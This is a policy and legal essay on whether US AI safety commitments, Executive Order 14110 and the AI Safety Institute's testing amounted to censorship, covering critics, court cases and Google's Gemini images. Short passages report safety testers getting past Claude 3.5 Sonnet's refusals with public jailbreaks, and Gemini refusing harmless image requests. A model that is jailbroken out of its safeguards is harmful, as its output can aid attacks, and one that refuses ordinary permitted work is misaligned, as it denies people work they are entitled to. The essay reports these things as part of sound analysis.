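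Companies never had to file these quarterly reports. The comment period ended on 11 October 2024, and AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) listed the rule as unfinished in mid-November. The department had not issued a final version by 20 January 2025, when President Donald Trump revoked the order the rule was based on.

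### What the US AI Safety Institute tested

The institute's planned work covered both dangerous capabilities and bias from the start. When Harris announced it in November 2023, the White House said that it would evaluate dangerous capabilities, carry out red-teaming, and write technical guidance for regulators on subjects that included watermarks, privacy and harmful algorithmic discrimination.

The institute, since renamed, could not require companies to hand over their models. On 29 August 2024 it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements also provided for joint research on measuring and reducing safety risks. The announcement did not list the risks, so the agreements neither required tests for bias nor ruled them out.

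Biden was more specific in a national security memorandum on 24 October. He told the institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests would cover whether the models could help with cyber attacks or with biological or chemical weapons, and whether they could carry out malicious acts autonomously. He also asked the institute to give developers guidance on risks to "safety, security, and trustworthiness", and NIST cited this request as one basis for the second misuse draft.

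The institute published two evaluations of new models before Biden left office, both carried out with its British counterpart:

| Model | Published | Subjects tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | November 2024 | Biology, cyber attacks, software and AI development, strength of safeguards |
| OpenAI's o1 | December 2024 | Biology, cyber attacks, software and AI development |

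The testers asked, for example, whether a model could solve hacking exercises or help with laboratory research, and compared it with earlier models. They tested software development partly because a model that can do AI research might speed up the development of more dangerous systems. Neither report has a section on bias, misinformation or political content.

The test of safeguards came closest to the question of what a model may say. The American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of them got the model to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked. The institute was measuring whether Anthropic's own restrictions held, and it did not tell the company to add new ones. It also did not certify either model as safe or decide whether the companies could release them. Anthropic had already released its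 model in October, about four weeks before the report appeared.

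## How critics turned the grouping into a charge of censorship

Marc Andreessen made the censorship charge on 6 June 2023, six weeks before the first companies signed the July commitments and nearly five months before Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The grouping in those documents therefore did not create the charge, but it gave critics official wording to quote for something many of them already believed.

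### Andreessen's essay of June 2023

Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, which published his essay "Why AI Will Save the World" on its website. He told the technology writer Ben Thompson that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). The essay discusses five fears about AI: that it will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful output, take people's jobs, cause severe inequality, and help bad people do bad things.

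Andreessen treats the fear that AI will kill people separately from the fear that it will produce harmful output. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", because AI is mathematics and code and wants nothing. He writes that concern about hate speech and misinformation "branched off from and somewhat took over" that older worry. He says the original AI safety people dislike the shift, and some now want to rename their subject "AI notkilleveryoneism". Andreessen thought this original group had formed a cult, but he did not accuse them of wanting speech rules.

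He gets the terminology partly wrong. He assigns "AI safety" to people who fear death and "AI alignment" to people who fear harm to society. But researchers who worried about loss of control had used "alignment" for years to mean making a system pursue the goals its designers intended. The mistake helps his argument because it lets him ask whose values the AI will follow, a question that is harder to answer for political opinions than for whether a model should help someone make a virus.

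Andreessen then compares AI with social media, where he says he had a "front row seat" to the disputes over trust and safety. His argument has five steps:

1. Any service that carries or generates speech will have some restrictions. Every country bans some content, and almost every society rejects child pornography and incitement to violence.
2. Once a framework exists for restricting even the worst content, government agencies and activist groups demand that it cover more.
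3. This expansion is an "inevitability".
4. The same concerns are now moving from social media to AI.
5. AI will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world", so rules about its output will matter much more than rules about posts.

The third step is the weakest. Andreessen accepts that restrictions are unavoidable, so if every restriction must expand, no policy could prevent the result he fears. In *'Don't let the thought police suppress A.I.,' argues Marc Andreessen*, Gordon (2023) notes that Andreessen also gave counterexamples, praising Twitter and the newsletter service Substack as exceptions, and that Twitter had reversed many of its moderation decisions after Elon Musk bought it. Gordon adds that Andreessen gave no specific example of AI censorship going too far.

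The fourth step depends on a narrow idea of bias. Andreessen calls "algorithmic bias" the "mathematical counterpart" of hate speech. That description fits a chatbot that insults an ethnic group, but not a program that ranks qualified women below less qualified men. The order's civil rights section was mainly about decisions like that ranking, in areas such as hiring, housing and lending. If those decisions are left out, bias is only a question of what an AI system may express.

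Andreessen agreed with the last of the five fears. *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes him accepting that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. The order's reporting duty mostly concerned that danger, so a reader could share his view of speech and still support the duty. But his slippery slope argument makes no exception for weapons. By his reasoning, stopping a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent would also lead to wider restrictions.

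### From two concerns to a single enemy

In a manifesto published in October 2023, two weeks before Biden signed the order, Andreessen ignored the difference in aims between people who worried about extinction and people who moderated posts. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes his list of "bad ideas", which he presents as twelve names for one "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life. The list includes "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics", alongside "sustainability" and "de-growth".

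The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied that Andreessen was conflating the two groups. Andreessen's June essay partly supports this criticism. He separates the two concerns, but he calls both kinds of people "doomers" and puts "AI safety expert", "AI ethicist" and "AI risk researcher" in one profession that he says is paid to spread alarm. Evidence about the researchers also supports Patel. The two camps had quarrelled publicly in March 2023 over the letter calling for a pause, and Roytburg and Miller later found that most of the camps' research collaborations stayed within one field.

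Other critics tried to explain how the groups could be working together. In April 2024, The Federalist's *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* attributed the alliance to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and in which many people fear that AI will cause human extinction. It argued that effective altruists were uniting "a coalition of leftist issues groups" inside the administration, and that the effect was political censorship of AI. Its evidence was mainly donations from a Facebook co-founder and Paul Christiano's appointment to a senior post at the US AI Safety Institute.

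That evidence may show that people worried about extinction had influence, but not that they used it against speech. The article quotes a draft bill from a group it connects with the movement, and the quoted powers concern model weights, hardware and a halt to development. Three months after the article, Christiano's institute published its first guide to misuse, which explicitly left bias to other documents.

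By December 2024 Andreessen was blaming the companies more directly. According to UnHerd, he told the journalist Bari Weiss that AI companies "were born as censorship machines" and had learned from social media companies to build in the controls from the start. He cited pictures from Google's Gemini, called the results "100% intentional", and said most people at these companies agreed with the politics behind them. If he was right about the staff, the companies needed little government pressure, which makes his complaint about the products more plausible but weakens the case that federal documents were responsible for them.

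### Why the comparison with social media persuaded people

Many of Andreessen's readers already believed that federal officials had used the language of safety to control social media posts. *The Mechanics of Government Censorship*, a Senate Commerce Committee report prepared under the committee's Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, describes part of that history and cites material from as late as September 2025. In 2018 Congress unanimously created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to protect government networks and infrastructure such as power grids. According to the committee, CISA later began responding to false claims about elections. It met regularly with social media companies and practised "switchboarding", forwarding them posts that election officials had reported.

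CISA also used the term "malinformation" for statements that are factual but "used out of context to mislead, harm, or manipulate". People will naturally be suspicious of a security agency that concerns itself with true statements. The committee blames the Biden administration for turning CISA into a "thought police", but by its own account the agency was already forwarding posts during the 2020 election, when Donald Trump was president.

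The other part of the dispute concerned the White House itself. In May 2024 the House Judiciary Committee's *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* accused officials of a months-long campaign to make Facebook, Google and Amazon censor posts, videos and books. The committee said Facebook, YouTube and Amazon had changed their moderation policies by the end of 2021 in response to the administration's criticism.

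Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, gave this account some support in an August 2024 letter to the committee's chairman, Jim Jordan. He wrote that senior officials had repeatedly pressed Meta in 2021 to remove some COVID-19 content, including humour and satire. He called the pressure wrong and said he regretted not speaking out more, but he also wrote that Meta had made its own decisions about what to remove.

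The letter was about social media posts, not AI models. It still mattered to the argument about AI because Amazon, Google and Meta were three of the seven companies that made commitments at the White House in July 2023. Anyone who believed the committee would wonder what officials had wanted from them this time. The committee's report and Zuckerberg's letter came after the commitments, so they better explain why the charge gained support in 2024 than how it began.

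Critics also used "AI censorship" to mean both restricting what an AI model produces, which was Andreessen's complaint, and using AI to find and remove what people write. The National Science Foundation (NSF) had funded work related to the second. The Senate Commerce Committee counted more than a hundred NSF grants for research on misinformation between 2021 and 2023, worth over $66 million. One gave the University of Wisconsin $5 million for a dashboard to help officials identify and "strategically correct" trending misinformation on social media.

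These grants are evidence that officials were interested in policing online posts, but not that anyone tried to restrict a chatbot. In a March 2024 memo on agencies' own AI, the Biden administration had also treated using AI to block protected speech as a risk to people's rights.

### The House report of December 2024

On 18 December 2024, Republican majority staff of the House Judiciary Committee and its subcommittee on the "weaponization" of government published the fullest version of the charge, *Censorship's Next Frontier*. The report connects NIST's work to the July commitments, the executive order and the AI Safety Institute, and argues that the voluntary measures among them were really threats.

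The documents in this timeline are connected. The companies named the NIST framework in the second July commitment, Biden cited it in the order, and the institute then drafted guidance that he had requested. But the sequence began with Congress rather than Biden, since a law passed in 2020 had called for the framework. The government's interest in bias also did not grow steadily. Bias was on the red-teaming list in July 2023, but it was absent from the order's interim reporting list in October and outside the scope of the institute's first misuse guide in July 2024. NIST's guide to generative AI fits the staff's account better, since it went further on bias and false content than any of the earlier documents.

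The staff had access to the sources. The House Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government had included all of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) in the record of a February 2024 hearing. Yet several of the report's quotations and paraphrases differ in meaning from the originals, which include the White House fact sheet on the July commitments and the order as published in the Federal Register.

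| What the staff quoted or reported | What the original contains |
|---|---|
| "Algorithmic discrimination", from the July fact sheet | A description of an earlier order that told federal agencies to protect the public from it |
| "Responsible innovation", from the same fact sheet | A description of legislation that the administration hoped to pass |
| "Harmful bias", from the same fact sheet | A promise by the companies to prioritise research on avoiding it |
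| Companies in the September round made "the same" commitments | A revised text, in which the red-teaming list applied only "where relevant" |
| The order directed the Justice Department to prevent algorithmic discrimination | An instruction to coordinate the enforcement of existing law and hold a meeting of civil rights offices |
| The UK institute would examine bias and misinformation | A sentence that continues to "humanity losing control of AI completely" |

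The quoted words are genuine, and the paraphrase of the Justice Department's task has some basis. Section 7.1 required the meeting within 90 days, and preventing algorithmic discrimination was one of its topics. But the officials were to discuss how to use their existing powers, and the order gave them no new authority over AI developers. A meeting about biased decisions in housing or policing also has little to do with the opinions a chatbot expresses.

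Most of the critics' changes make the documents look more like instructions to companies about their products than they were. The White House is partly to blame. Its fact sheet overstated the companies' promise on bias and mixed it with the administration's other work on discrimination, so a hurried reader could easily have mistaken all of it for a single programme.

The staff also drew on testimony from Greg Lukianoff, who runs the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression. *Greg Lukianoff testimony before the House Judiciary Committee, February 6, 2024* describes the foundation as a nonpartisan non-profit. His involvement suggests that worry about government influence on AI speech extended beyond Republican politicians, but the staff still took a quotation out of context.

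### How politicians used the charge

The Republican Party had already adopted the charge of censorship when the House report appeared. Lawfare notes that the party's 2024 platform called for repealing Executive Order 14110 and replacing it with a policy "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The platform objected to the whole order, so repeal would also remove the reporting requirement on weapons and cyber attacks.

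Harriet Hageman, a Republican congresswoman from Wyoming who had served on the subcommittee, repeated the report's quotations in July 2026, long after Trump revoked the order. Her opinion article, *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI* (Hageman, 2026), quotes the staff's claim that the administration had pressed private companies to "advance equity", stop "algorithmic discrimination" and "mitigate the production of harmful ...". None of these phrases is in the July commitments. In the order, "advance equity" introduces a duty on agencies that run public benefits programmes.

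Hageman also repeats the claim that companies "raced to comply", even letting the government inspect models before release, but she does not mention what the inspectors were looking for. Both the US institute's evaluations under Biden and the order's interim reporting list dealt with dangers such as biological and cyber attacks. Without that context, testing whether a model would help with a biological weapon sounds like the government screening a chatbot's answers before the public can see them.

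Her article also uses "AI censorship" to mean both the use of AI to police posts, as with tools funded by NSF grants, and the government's influence over AI models. She describes her proposed remedy, the Preventing AI Censorship Act, mainly in terms of the first. It would let people sue officials who use AI to violate their speech rights. *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship*, from the Office of Rep. Harriet Hageman, adds that the bill carries out a request in Trump's March 2026 policy framework to stop agencies from coercing AI providers into altering content for partisan reasons. Such a law could protect speech without affecting safety tests of AI models for weapons risks.

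### A shared word

Grouping bias with catastrophic risk let critics link AI safety to the control of speech in four ways, through a shared word, test, institution and form of informal pressure. The documents support some of these links much better than others.

The shared word "safety" is easy to find in the White House text of July 2023, which lists bias under the heading of Safety and places "trust and safety teams" beside "AI safety research". Harris's definition of AI safety that November also included misinformation. Critics have less basis for the charge in the executive order, because it separates safety from equity.

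The common vocabulary does not prove that there was a common purpose, but officials did little to prevent the confusion. Neither the July commitments nor the order's provisions on testing and reporting contain an assurance about lawful speech. Biden mentioned First Amendment rights in the principle on privacy, where he warned that the misuse of personal data could discourage people from exercising them. The administration could easily have addressed the suspicion directly by adding a sentence to section 4 that excluded lawful opinions from the reports.

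### A shared test

The Senate Commerce Committee makes the most careful argument about testing. It explains that red-teaming traditionally meant looking for technical weaknesses that hackers could exploit, and that the Biden administration expanded the term to cover social harms by including "harmful or discriminatory outputs" in the order's definition. The committee found the same definition in the institute's January 2025 draft on misuse, so a guide about weapons and cyber attacks also defined testing to include bias.

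The texts support this link, though the committee overstates it. It claims that the expanded definition includes "misinformation operations", but the definition it quotes does not mention misinformation. NIST did add "inaccurate" outputs in its guide to generative AI, which would have been better evidence. Of the twelve risks in that guide, the committee names hateful content, bias, information integrity and obscene content, but leaves out information security and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

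A shared definition also doesn't determine what happens after a test. The test would become censorship only if someone set a standard for acceptable answers and penalised the companies that missed it, and neither the order nor NIST's guidance did so.

### A shared institution

NIST wrote both the advice on fairness and the guidance on dangerous capabilities, so they also had a real institutional link. The Senate committee argues that the guidance was more than advice, because NIST had started a testing programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). It claims that the administration "required" companies to take part if they had made the White House pledges. It cites, among other sources, the August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, but the institute could not compel either company to sign. The order likewise told NIST to write guidelines "with the aim of promoting consensus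 industry standards", which meant persuading companies to adopt them.

CISA's history is stronger evidence for the committee. Congress gave the agency a security task with support from both parties, and by the committee's account it moved into disputes over speech without any new law. An AI safety body whose remit already included bias would have needed to expand less to do the same. This is a good reason to write limits into such a body's mandate, which the committee recommends for the institute and for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, an NSF programme that gives researchers access to computing power.

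The comparison supports a warning about future censorship more than a finding that censorship had occurred. The committee itself writes that the administration was "beginning to establish" an apparatus "capable of" censoring AI, and that a censorship regime "may have been only a matter of time". One of its examples from the research programme is a project at the University of California, Berkeley, on whether language models can measure things such as income inequality and the representation of race in stories. The researchers were studying how well models analyse text, though their results might interest someone who wanted to control a chatbot.

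### A shared form of informal pressure

The last link is jawboning, or informal government pressure on private companies to restrict speech. A White House that invites companies to make voluntary promises while preparing regulation has influence over them even if nobody makes a threat. In the July text, the administration called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and wrote that managing the risks would take "new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement". In the fact sheet, it promised to "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities".

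The documents therefore support the House staff's claim that the companies made their "voluntary" promises under pressure, but they give much less support to the claim that the pressure was aimed at speech. Zuckerberg described officials who objected to particular kinds of COVID-19 content, including jokes. In July 2023, by contrast, the companies promised to test for bias, study it, publish what they found and mark AI-made images and audio. The text does not name any opinion, joke or disputed claim that a model should refuse to produce.

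Public documents can't show whether officials asked for more in private. Jordan looked for such requests in 2025 by asking Apple, Microsoft and other technology companies for records of their dealings with the Biden administration over AI, as Bloomberg's Billy House reported in *Key House Republican Pushes Apple, Microsoft in Online Censorship Fight* (2025). His committee's staff had already published their conclusion that the administration had pressed AI companies to censor.

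## Whether the documents compelled or caused censorship

The charge of censorship combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that federal officials coerced companies into restricting what their models say. The second is that the officials' actions changed the models' answers. Either claim could be true without the other, because a company may ignore a threat, or may change its product to please an official who never made one.

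### Where persuasion becomes coercion

Officials in the United States may criticise speech and urge companies to stop carrying it, but they violate the First Amendment if they use state power to force companies to stop. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission on youth morality had sent a book distributor, Max Silverstein & Sons, at least 35 notices naming publications it considered objectionable, among them the novel *Peyton Place*. The commission could not ban a book or prosecute anyone, but its notices usually reminded the distributor that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask how the distributor had responded. The distributor sent its unsold copies back to the publishers. The Court held that it had not complied voluntarily, because people do not lightly disregard officials'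 "thinly veiled threats" to prosecute them.

In a footnote, the Supreme Court distinguished the notices from a "purely advisory" state bulletin of specifications in an earlier case. NIST's guidance on AI looks more like the bulletin, since NIST could not punish developers or refer them for prosecution.

The Supreme Court applied the same rule in May 2024 in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. Maria Vullo regulated insurers in New York. The National Rifle Association (NRA), which campaigns for gun rights, alleged that she had offered to be less interested in unrelated legal violations by the insurance market Lloyd's if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Court held that this would be unconstitutional if true, and that an inducement can be as coercive as a threat. A plaintiff must plausibly allege conduct that a reasonable person could understand, in context, as a threat of government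 action meant to punish or suppress speech. The NRA won on that point, but an appeals court dismissed the suit in 2025, according to the reference article of the same name.

Lower courts often use four factors to tell persuasion from coercion. The Congressional Research Service describes this test as non-exclusive, and no single factor decides a case.

| Factor | Vullo and Lloyd's, as the NRA alleged | The July 2023 commitments |
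|---|---|---|
| Word choice and tone | She wanted to use her powers to weaken the NRA | Companies have a "duty" to make products safe and earn trust |
| Regulatory authority | She could investigate insurers and obtain large fines | The White House had no direct power over AI models, but it led agencies that regulated the companies |
| Whether the company perceived a threat | Lloyd's called the gun issue a regulatory and legal matter, and cut its ties | Companies signed publicly, then left many promises unfulfilled |
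| Mention of adverse consequences | She would overlook violations if Lloyd's complied | Binding rules would follow, with no stated penalty for refusing to sign |

The second factor gives critics their best argument. In July 2023 the Justice Department was suing Google over its search and advertising businesses, and news organisations had just reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI. The House Judiciary Committee argued in its May 2024 report on social media that the White House had leverage because companies had other policy concerns involving the administration. The companies that made AI commitments also had such concerns. If an official had offered Google a milder lawsuit in return for different chatbot answers, *Vullo* would apply directly.

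The commitments lack the other element of the test, a target. Rhode Island's commission listed particular books, and Vullo singled out gun groups, but the commitments name no opinion that models should stop expressing. The signatories' partial compliance also suggests that they did not feel threatened. Wang and colleagues found that they had met only about half of the indicators by the end of 2024, and the administration imposed no known penalty on those that fell short.

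### A duty to report

Reporting under the order was compulsory, and wilfully failing to provide information under the Defense Production Act can bring a fine or up to a year in prison. But Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, in a separate opinion in *Vullo*, warned against treating all coercion as a violation of free speech, since enforcing any law involves some coercion. A court must also ask how the coercion harmed someone's speech. Under the order, a developer could release a model unchanged even after telling the Commerce Department that it could help with a biological weapon.

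A duty to report can violate the First Amendment by itself. In September 2024, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The judges thought this forced companies to take positions on controversial questions. Developers could have made a similar argument if the Commerce Department had demanded their tests for political or racial bias. Their argument would have been somewhat weaker, because California published the companies' reports, while the Defense Production Act restricted disclosure of what developers told the department. It would not have applied to the order's interim list, which covered only dangerous capabilities.

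### What *Murthy* required plaintiffs to prove

The Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), decided four weeks after *Vullo*, shows how hard it is to prove that officials caused a private company's decision. Two states and five social media users had sued federal officials over the removal of posts about COVID-19 and elections. Some officials had written aggressively to the platforms. One complained to Facebook, "Internally we have been considering our options on what to do about it."

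The Court did not decide whether this was coercion, because it found that the plaintiffs had no standing, the legal right to bring the case. They wanted an injunction, an order about future conduct, so they had to show a substantial risk that:

1. at least one platform would soon restrict the speech of at least one plaintiff
2. it would do so in response to at least one of the officials they were suing

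The plaintiffs could not connect particular removals to particular officials. Facebook had removed false health claims since 2018, and it expanded its COVID-19 rules in early February 2021, before White House officials began communicating with it. Platforms also told officials several times that posts the officials had flagged broke no rule. The Supreme Court accepted that the government had played a role in at least some moderation choices, but rejected the lower court's assumption that the government was partly responsible for all of them.

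*Murthy* therefore did not clear the Biden administration. The case ended in March 2026 with a settlement, which MTSU's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* describes as barring the surgeon general and two agencies from coercing social media companies to remove content. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Settles Lawsuits* (2026) cites the trial court's finding that officials had probably caused platforms to remove some plaintiffs, but the Supreme Court had written that many of that court's findings appeared to be "clearly erroneous". By 2026 the department was under President Trump, who agreed with the plaintiffs about censorship, so the settlement is weak evidence of what a contested trial would have found.

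A user who sued over a chatbot's answers would face a harder task than the plaintiffs in *Murthy*, because a chatbot may refuse a question once and answer it a minute later, while a removed post leaves a record. The user would have to show that the model would have answered differently without federal pressure, and that the pressure was likely to continue. An injunction against Biden's order would have had no purpose after Trump revoked it in January 2025.

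### Whether AI output is protected speech

The coercion cases involved someone's protected speech: the publishers' books, the NRA's advocacy or the users' posts. As of late 2026, courts had not settled whether a chatbot's answers have the same protection.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to display as expressive. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether that would still hold if the platform left the choices to an AI model. The best-known ruling on a chatbot's output came in May 2025, in a Florida case about a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Federal judge Anne Conway was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals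 court reviewed her decision.

Courts have had less difficulty when a person uses AI to make something. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on deceptive election content, in a case brought by the maker of an AI-assisted parody of Kamala Harris. Several later disputes concern what companies owe for their tools' output:

- **Libel:** Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, discusses the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google over statements its AI tools generated about him. Starbuck is trying to prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Courts derive that requirement from the First Amendment.
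- **Violence:** Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports on a woman who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University. She is asking a federal court to reject OpenAI's free speech defence.
- **Sexual images:** xAI has sued to block a Minnesota law against "nudification" tools, which make it look as if a real person is undressed. Masnick and Gellis, in *strict scrutiny*, a collection of posts on the website Techdirt, include a post that condemns the tools but calls the law far too broad.

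Commentators disagree about how the law should treat AI output. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that it is speech, not conduct, and that treating it as conduct would let the government determine what AI may produce. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, wants courts to hold the companies accountable for real harm. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center took a middle position at a panel in Congress that September. She thought that some of what developers do to create chatbots is expressive, but that no extreme answer is right, and that government control over the information and viewpoints people receive is probably the largest First Amendment danger (NetCaucus, 2026).

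Iorio's point suggests that the censorship charge does not depend on machines having rights. If officials forced a developer to remove conservative arguments from a chatbot's answers, users could complain that the government had limited what they may read. A rule against step-by-step help with making a nerve agent would be much easier to defend, because the government's interest is stronger and the rule need not favour any opinion.

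### Bias in decisions and bias in expression

"Bias" can refer to a bank's software refusing loans to qualified Black applicants, or to a chatbot describing Black people in an insulting way. Refusing a loan is a decision about a person, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 already prohibited that kind of discrimination. A bank cannot defend a refusal by calling it an opinion. The chatbot's description is expression, and no general federal law prohibits a company from publishing an insulting or politically slanted description.

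The remedies also differ. An investigator can compare the loan decisions with applicants' incomes and repayment histories, and the bank can reconsider the refusals. Correcting a chatbot means changing what it tells its users, so someone has to decide which answer is better. If a government decides this on a matter of lawful opinion, that is close to what people ordinarily mean by censorship.

Section 7 of Executive Order 14110 mostly concerns decisions, including those about bail, public benefits, hiring, tenants and credit. Its provisions on those decisions would have applied equally to software that generates no text, so the censorship charge doesn't fit them. The charge does fit a smaller group of provisions that could affect expression: the companies' promises on bias in general-purpose models, the "discriminatory outputs" in the order's definition of red-teaming, and NIST's later advice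 on stereotypes and false content.

Some uses of a chatbot combine the two kinds of bias. If a manager asks a chatbot to summarise two employees' records, and it describes the man as a leader and the woman as helpful, the summaries are expression, but they may determine who gets promoted. Civil rights law can deal with discrimination in the promotion without a federal rule on the chatbot's wording. A developer might still change the wording to protect its customers from lawsuits.

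### Lukianoff's case for the charge

Greg Lukianoff of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) argued more carefully than most politicians when he testified on 6 February 2024. He feared that a "regulatory panic" could let a few people use safety or alignment as a reason to limit what everyone else may say or ask. FIRE had already challenged state laws on online speech in New York and Utah, and was about to file a Supreme Court brief on jawboning.

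He based this on the view that knowledge comes from endless, decentralised testing, in which even mistaken ideas have some use. He thought heavy regulation would threaten this testing by leaving a few approved companies in control of AI. He called this regulatory capture, in which established companies benefit from rules that keep out competitors. If those companies' models shared a political bias, people would receive one set of "official facts" with no rival model to check them against, even if the government never ordered any particular answer.

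To illustrate the existing bias, Lukianoff told the subcommittee that his staff had asked ChatGPT for poems on why each of its members was the best politician in the country, and that it refused only for some Republicans. The Democrats' staff tried the same thing and, according to the record of the House Judiciary Committee's *Hearing on the Weaponization of the Federal Government* (2024), submitted twelve ChatGPT poems, eleven of them praising Republicans, including the chairman, Jim Jordan. Chatbots can answer the same request differently each time, so a fair test would have repeated every request many times and counted the refusals. Even a consistent difference would have been evidence only about OpenAI's product and would not have shown who caused the difference.

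Lukianoff's written statement does not mention the July commitments or Biden's order, but his argument can apply to both. The first companies to make the commitments were among the largest in the field, and they agreed to develop shared standards with government involvement. A company that hopes to influence future rules has a reason to produce answers that officials will like. It might leave no evidence of doing so, because it would act before anyone asked.

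The best reply to the charge of censorship is that the documents did little to keep new companies out of the market or make models alike. The reporting duty affected few companies and did not require a licence, so a new company could release a chatbot with any political slant. Meta signed the commitments and still published its model weights. Elon Musk's xAI, which did not sign in either round in 2023, released its chatbot Grok that November and advertised that Grok would answer questions other systems rejected.

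That reply works better for the 2023 documents than for Lukianoff's warning about later rules. FIRE's *Greg Lukianoff testifies before Congress on ‘chilling threat’ to free speech* presents his testimony as a defence of lasting principles against restrictive regulation of new technology. His concern applies to either party. R Street's *AI and Technologies of Freedom in the Age of “Weaponized” Government* observed that lawmakers on each side expected to be the victims and thought the other side's fears were exaggerated. In 2025 Trump signed an order against "woke AI", which raised the same concern about a Republican government.

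### Google's pictures of the past

Two weeks after Lukianoff testified, critics found what looked like a clear example of AI censorship. Google's Gemini app had recently begun to generate pictures of people. Users who asked for German soldiers of 1943 received images that included Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Others got similarly inaccurate pictures of America's founders and of popes. For some users, the app refused to draw white people. Google stopped the app from generating images of people on 22 February 2024.

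Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave two explanations on the company's blog the next day. First, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for, say, football players would not produce only one ethnic group, but it had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Second, the model had become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan wrote that Google did not want the app to create inaccurate historical images. His account fits the results, though it came from a company that was trying to limit the damage.

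In a December 2024 report, the House Judiciary Committee's staff noted that Gemini's technical report cites the White House commitments and concluded that Google's efforts to comply with them "may have" caused the outputs. The citation shows that Google had the commitments in mind when it described its testing, but not that anyone changed the image generator because of them. Raghavan also wrote that the feature ran on a separate model, Imagen 2, so a report on the Gemini models is indirect evidence about the pictures.

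The committee's own witness, Google's governance lead, weakened the theory by testifying that external testing was the only thing in the commitments that the company was not already doing. If so, Google's internal work on bias began before the commitments. In 2018, Google had published a principle against creating or reinforcing unfair bias, three years after its photo software labelled two Black people as gorillas. It had obvious commercial reasons to avoid a similar embarrassment. In July 2022, a year before the commitments, OpenAI announced that it had adjusted DALL-E 2 to show more diverse people when a request did not specify race or gender.

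This resembles the evidence in *Murthy* that Facebook had its own policy before the officials became involved, but it does not entirely rule out federal influence. A public promise could have made Google expand its work on bias or keep an adjustment it would otherwise have dropped. The commitments also brought in outside testers, who could have complained of too many white faces and prompted a change. The staff did not show that either happened.

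NIST's advice on stereotypes in generated images could not have caused the episode, because NIST published it five months later. The order's interim reporting list did not include bias. The July commitments are therefore the most plausible federal influence. In them, Google promised to give "significant attention" to bias when it tested its models. Keeping that promise might have helped Google find the fault before the public did, for example by testing a request for a German soldier of 1943.

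### Evidence that would settle the question

The most direct evidence would be an internal Google message linking the tuning to a request from an official or to fear of one. At the February hearing, Jordan read out a similar message that the committee had found in its work on booksellers, an internal Amazon email in which staff asked whether the administration wanted them to remove books or was more concerned about search results. A comparable email about Gemini would be much stronger evidence than a citation in a technical report.

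Researchers could also run the same requests through versions of a model from before and after July 2023. They would need to compare the results with those from companies that had not signed the commitments, because the whole industry was changing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that women appeared in 20% of a signatory's pictures of chief executives before the commitments and 45% afterwards. If the share rose from 20% to 40% at a similar company that did not sign, most of the change probably had other causes. The remaining five percentage points might reflect the commitments or some other difference between the companies.

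The companies signed at three different times, which allows a further check. If answers changed soon after each group signed, and not before, federal influence would be more likely. Records of the companies' internal decisions would still matter, because a company might have an unrelated reason to change its model when it signed, such as releasing a new version.

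## What happened when bias and security risks were handled separately

In 2025 the US and UK governments removed bias and misinformation from the work of the institutes that tested frontier models, but kept the security tests. This allows only a rough check on whether grouping the subjects in 2023 had mattered, because both countries had recently changed governments and AI models were improving quickly. If the censorship charge depended on the grouping, critics should have dropped it once the subjects were separated, and rules on catastrophic risk alone should have met less resistance.

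| Date | Change | Bias and false content | Weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | Civil rights section ends | Reporting duty ends |
| 14 February 2025 | UK renames its institute | Left to other programmes | Tests continue, with more work on crime |
| June 2025 | US renames its institute CAISI | No role in the new mandate | Voluntary tests continue |
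| 23 July 2025 | AI Action Plan | NIST to delete "misinformation" and diversity from its framework | CAISI to evaluate frontier models |
| 23 July 2025 | Order against "woke AI" | Rules for the models that agencies buy | None |
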